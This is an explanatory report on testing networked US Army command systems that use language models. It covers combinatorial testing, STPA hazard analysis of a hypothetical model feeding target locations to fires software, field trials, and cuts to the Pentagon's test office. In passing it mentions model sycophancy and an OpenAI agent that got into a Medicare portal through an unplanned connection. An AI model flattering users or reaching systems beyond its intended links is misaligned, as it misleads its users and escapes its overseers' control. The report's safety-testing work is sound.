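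Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical as components are added. If a force joins 20 components, and each has either current or outdated data, there are 1,048,576 (2^20) possible combinations. At one minute each, testing them all would take about two years of nonstop work.

Combinatorial testing reduces the work by covering every small combination of states instead of every complete one. Testers use a covering array, a list of test runs in which every pair of states occurs at least once. The 20 components have 760 possible pairs of states, but each run tests 190 of them, and eight well-chosen runs cover them all. The number of runs grows slowly with the number of components. Participants in the Army's July 2026 trial of NGC2 used 90 technologies, according to Military Times' *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale* (2026). If each had two states,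 ten runs would cover every pair.

However, eight runs can miss a fault that needs three conditions. In the earlier artillery example, the battalion was in danger only because it had lost its radio link, the boundary was late and the guns were about to fire. The 20 components have 9,120 sets of three states, and one standard way of choosing the eight runs leaves out about a quarter of them. Fewer than 70 runs can cover all 9,120, but they could still miss a fault that needs four conditions. A covering array also doesn't test the order of events unless testers add it as another condition.

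Free text has no finite list of states, so testers have to sort messages into kinds, such as those with a missing date or an ambiguous place name, and test combinations of these kinds. This works only if the model treats messages of the same kind alike. O'Brien (2025), a data scientist at a US defence contractor, proposed an initial list of conditions that affect systems built on language models, because the usual academic and commercial tests lack the rigour that military testing needs. O'Brien also discusses sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. An officer who asks "That's the launcher, isn't it?" may get a different answer from one who asks "What is that?", so testers also need to vary the wording of questions.

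### Working back from the harm

Analysts using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed, start with a harm and work back to its possible causes. The method treats safety as a control problem. Each person or program that controls something acts on information about that thing's state, and accidents often happen when the information is wrong. Analysts therefore look for dangerous instructions as well as broken parts.

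In 2005, shortly before deploying its missile defence system, the US Missile Defense Agency used STPA to look for ways an interceptor could launch by mistake. Each element already had its own safety programme, but the combined system was too complex for older methods. Leveson uses a fictional system to describe the kinds of problem the analysts found, because the real design is secret.

In one case, the fire-control computer would enable a launcher if an operator gave permission and the computer had at least one "active" track. Operators could choose the rules for when a track stopped being active, and the designers had apparently not considered what would happen if someone switched off all the rules. Old tracks would then stay active, so an operator who gave permission by mistake could enable the launcher with no threat in the sky. In another case, the commands to enable and disable the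 launcher travelled on different channels. If the enable command was delayed, it could arrive after the disable command and leave the launcher enabled. The first problem can occur without any component failing, and testing each component separately could easily miss both.

Leveson says that evaluations have found STPA much more powerful than older methods and that engineers use it widely on automated systems in cars. STPA is her own method, so she is not a neutral judge of it, and nobody can count the dangers an analysis has missed until they cause accidents. But the missile defence examples are specific enough to show that STPA can find interactions in a real military system before they do harm.

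### A target's location, step by step

The method can be applied to a hypothetical link in which a language model reads a target's record in an intelligence database and sends the location to a fires system, the software that directs guns and rocket launchers.

The analysts first list the losses, meaning unacceptable outcomes. Examples are a strike that kills civilians or friendly troops, and a real missile launcher that escapes and fires.

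They then identify hazards, which are conditions that could lead to those losses. For example, the fires system might have the wrong location for a target, or no location for a real target.

Next, they draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. An officer instructs the model, the model sends the location to the fires system, and the fires system directs the gun crew. The crew reports back to the officer through the fires system. If an intelligence analyst corrects the database after the model has sent the location, the drawing shows that neither the fires system nor the officer receives the correction.

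In the fourth step, analysts look for unsafe control actions, which are instructions that would be dangerous in some circumstances. They consider four ways each instruction could go wrong.

| How the instruction could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't send it | A corrected location never reaches the fires system |
| The model sends it when it shouldn't | The location comes from a record that analysts have withdrawn |
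| It arrives at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The old location arrives after the correction and replaces it |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | The model keeps updating the location after the sensor has switched to another vehicle |

Finally, they write scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could happen. For example, a launcher moves two kilometres north. An analyst enters its new coordinates and adds the remark "moved 2 km north since Tuesday". The model reads both, mistakes the remark for a correction it still has to apply, and sends the fires system a location two kilometres too far north. The coordinates and the remark are both correct, and the location is valid, but the shells land two kilometres from the launcher.

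Designers can prevent this by not letting the model write coordinates. The model would send only the record's number, and ordinary code would copy the location from the database. To deal with late corrections, designers can give each location a version number and have the fires system reject any version older than the one it holds. Testers can then check that the location in the fires system matches the current record, whatever text the model has read. This is much easier than trying every possible remark. These measures would not have helped at Minab, where the record itself was out of date, so designers would also need a rule about how recently someone had observed the site.

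A system with 20 kinds of instruction would give the analysts 80 boxes like those in the table, which is manageable even if each needs several scenarios. But they can analyse only the links they know about. The OpenAI agent that got into the Medicare portal made a connection that would not have been on anyone's diagram of the system. STPA also gives no probabilities, so it can't show whether connecting a force's systems is safer than keeping them separate.

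Leveson also objects to building safety-critical software before engineers have specified what it must do, but Ding blames several accidents on specifying everything first and consulting users last. They are probably right about different kinds of fault. Soldiers who try an early version will quickly notice a confusing display, but they are unlikely to trigger a fault that occurs only under a rare combination of conditions.

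### What the Army has tested

The Army has relied heavily on soldiers to try early versions of NGC2. According to GAO, the 4th Infantry Division was to test one version of the software in monthly events called Ivy Sting from August 2025 to March 2026, followed by a larger rehearsal, Ivy Mass, in May. The 25th Infantry Division is testing the other version on older hardware throughout 2026, in events called Lightning Surge.

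The Army's test command evaluated an Ivy Sting event in January and February 2026. This was probably Ivy Sting 4, which Walker (2026), in *Army leaders encourage industry to 'bring your core strength'*, places at Fort Carson, Colorado. The evaluators reported progress in every layer of the system, from the applications to the radios. They found the radio and satellite links resilient and effective, though the event had "not stressed [them] to the fullest capacity".

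Some of the most relevant questions were left for later tests, including how the data layer and the cloud interact when connections are weak, intermittent or blocked, how to streamline data translation, and how well the system would survive new threats. Unplanned interactions seem especially likely when a link drops and returns, as in the example of the tanker that two battalions reserved.

The largest trial took place over ten days in July 2026 at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert. About 10,000 people took part, and troops firing blanks fought an opposing force across a 1,000-square-mile training area. Field tests are good at finding connectivity and usability problems. Axios reports that some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform because of connectivity problems. Others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets. In earlier testing,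 soldiers had to type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles, so the vendors redesigned the login.

It is unclear whether the automatic quarantine of one NGC2 application happened at Fort Irwin or had anything to do with the soldiers' loss of access. Either way, a quarantine can itself cause an interaction, because other applications may depend on the quarantined one. With 40 applications, testers could remove each one in turn in 40 runs, or every possible pair in 780 runs, to see what else stops working.

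On 29 July the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to expand to more units, starting with the headquarters of I Corps later in the year. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, called NGC2 "functional but not optimized" (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). Officials said some parts might not move forward (DefenseScoop, 2026). Army Secretary Dan Driscoll argued that the biggest risk was moving too slowly.

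The Army says that its events included contested environments, but there seems to be no public report on whether evaluators finished the checks left over from the winter. The public accounts of Fort Irwin also give no count of faults or wrong answers. Congress has also wanted more evidence. A December 2025 version of the annual defence bill would have withheld half of NGC2's development money until the Army sent lawmakers a detailed report, according to The Washington Times (2025).

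### Who tests the whole chain?

Congress established the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 as an independent Pentagon office for testing weapons under realistic conditions. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E could assess the effectiveness of 11 systems and judged only four fully effective, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Poor network connectivity was a common problem.

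DOT&E can test connected systems together. Each year it produces a classified assessment of US missile defence, which it describes as seven weapon systems joined to shared sensors and a command system. In 2025 another Pentagon body, the Joint Interoperability Test Command, tested five medical applications with the data system that supports them, according to DOT&E's *Joint Operational Medicine Information Systems (JOMIS)*. DOT&E has also sent Congress two reports on the use of the Joint Fires Network, which is used for targeting.

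Testing of this kind is far from routine. In fiscal 2025 the military ran no operational test of the Pentagon's main set of systems for cyber operations as a whole, though it kept fielding the components. DOT&E had too little data for even a preliminary assessment and repeated recommendations from the previous two years. Its annual report also says that to properly test long-range chains linking sensors to shooters, the Pentagon first needs realistic command networks that work across services and classification levels, as Maven does.

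In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered deep cuts to DOT&E, saying they would remove redundant work and save $300 million a year. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order also ended most contract support, which involved 100 to 200 people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*.

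Some of the posts have since returned. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists only 89 posts before the cut, but the same 30 afterwards, and 45 by January 2026. The land warfare group, which presumably covers NGC2, went from 19 posts to four and then five. DOT&E's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because of cancellations and mergers.

On these figures, each civilian post went from covering about three programmes to about four, so the loss of expertise may matter more than the average workload. Staff told GAO that they now had too many programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. An officer who knows radar but not software may approve a test plan for a joined system without noticing that a test condition is missing.

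Programmes that buy equipment through faster routes may avoid this scrutiny. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one such route were on DOT&E's list, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The Army uses that route for some NGC2 hardware and a separate one for most of the software.

DOT&E's annual report has no chapter on Maven or NGC2. Timing partly explains this, because the report covers the year to September 2025, when the Army had only just begun testing the NGC2 prototypes and Maven was not yet a formal acquisition programme. Outsiders can't easily tell whether either has since been added to DOT&E's oversight list, because viewing the current list requires a military access card (*T&E Oversight List*, 2026).

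The closest thing to an independent evaluation of Maven is classified. The inspectors general of the Pentagon and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency completed it in February 2026, after examining how the agency had integrated Maven. Its one recommendation is also classified and still open (Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*). In June the Pentagon's inspector general began checking progress on that recommendation and on those from four other reports (Department of War OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026)).

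MeriTalk reported that the evaluation aimed to assess how well the agency had brought Maven into its intelligence work and supplied it to the rest of the department. This stated aim does not mention language models. The Air Force also used Maven in a 2025 targeting experiment with air, land, sea and cyber forces, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force Capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management* (2025), but this was not an independent evaluation. There seems to be no public evaluation of Maven together with its language models.

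### What only shows up in use

Even a well-staffed test office would miss rare faults. If a harmful combination occurs once in 100,000 questions, a test of 1,000 questions has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. But if Maven's 100,000 users each ask one question a day, the combination will occur about once a day.

Monitoring can also catch changes that happen after testing, such as a new version of a language model or a unit that starts using a different abbreviation, and it can reveal connections that nobody designed. Ordinary software could compare the data flows in the platform's logs with the control structure that analysts drew, and report any link missing from the drawing. For example, if one agent began acting on notes that another had left in a supply form, the software would report the new link, provided the logs recorded who had read the notes.

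DOT&E plans to work with companies to build diagnostics into software so that problems are found earlier. These will help most with faults that have a visible sign, such as a failed connection or a location that doesn't match its record, but a plausible wrong answer may leave no such sign. Strict monitoring can also take working applications out of use. If each of NGC2's 40 applications triggered a false alarm once in 100 days, and every alarm led to a quarantine, a division would lose an application to a false alarm about every two and a half days.

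Monitoring helps only if someone can act in time. Staff who are warned ten minutes after an agent sends a tanker to the wrong depot can still recall it, but a warning after a gun has fired at the wrong place is useful only to investigators. Where a mistake can't be reversed, the military could first run the model in the background for a month. The model would propose a location for each target while staff kept sending their own, and software would record every difference. This would probably expose the double correction the first time an analyst wrote such a remark, without putting anyone at risk. It would not show how carefully officers check the model's locations once they rely on them.
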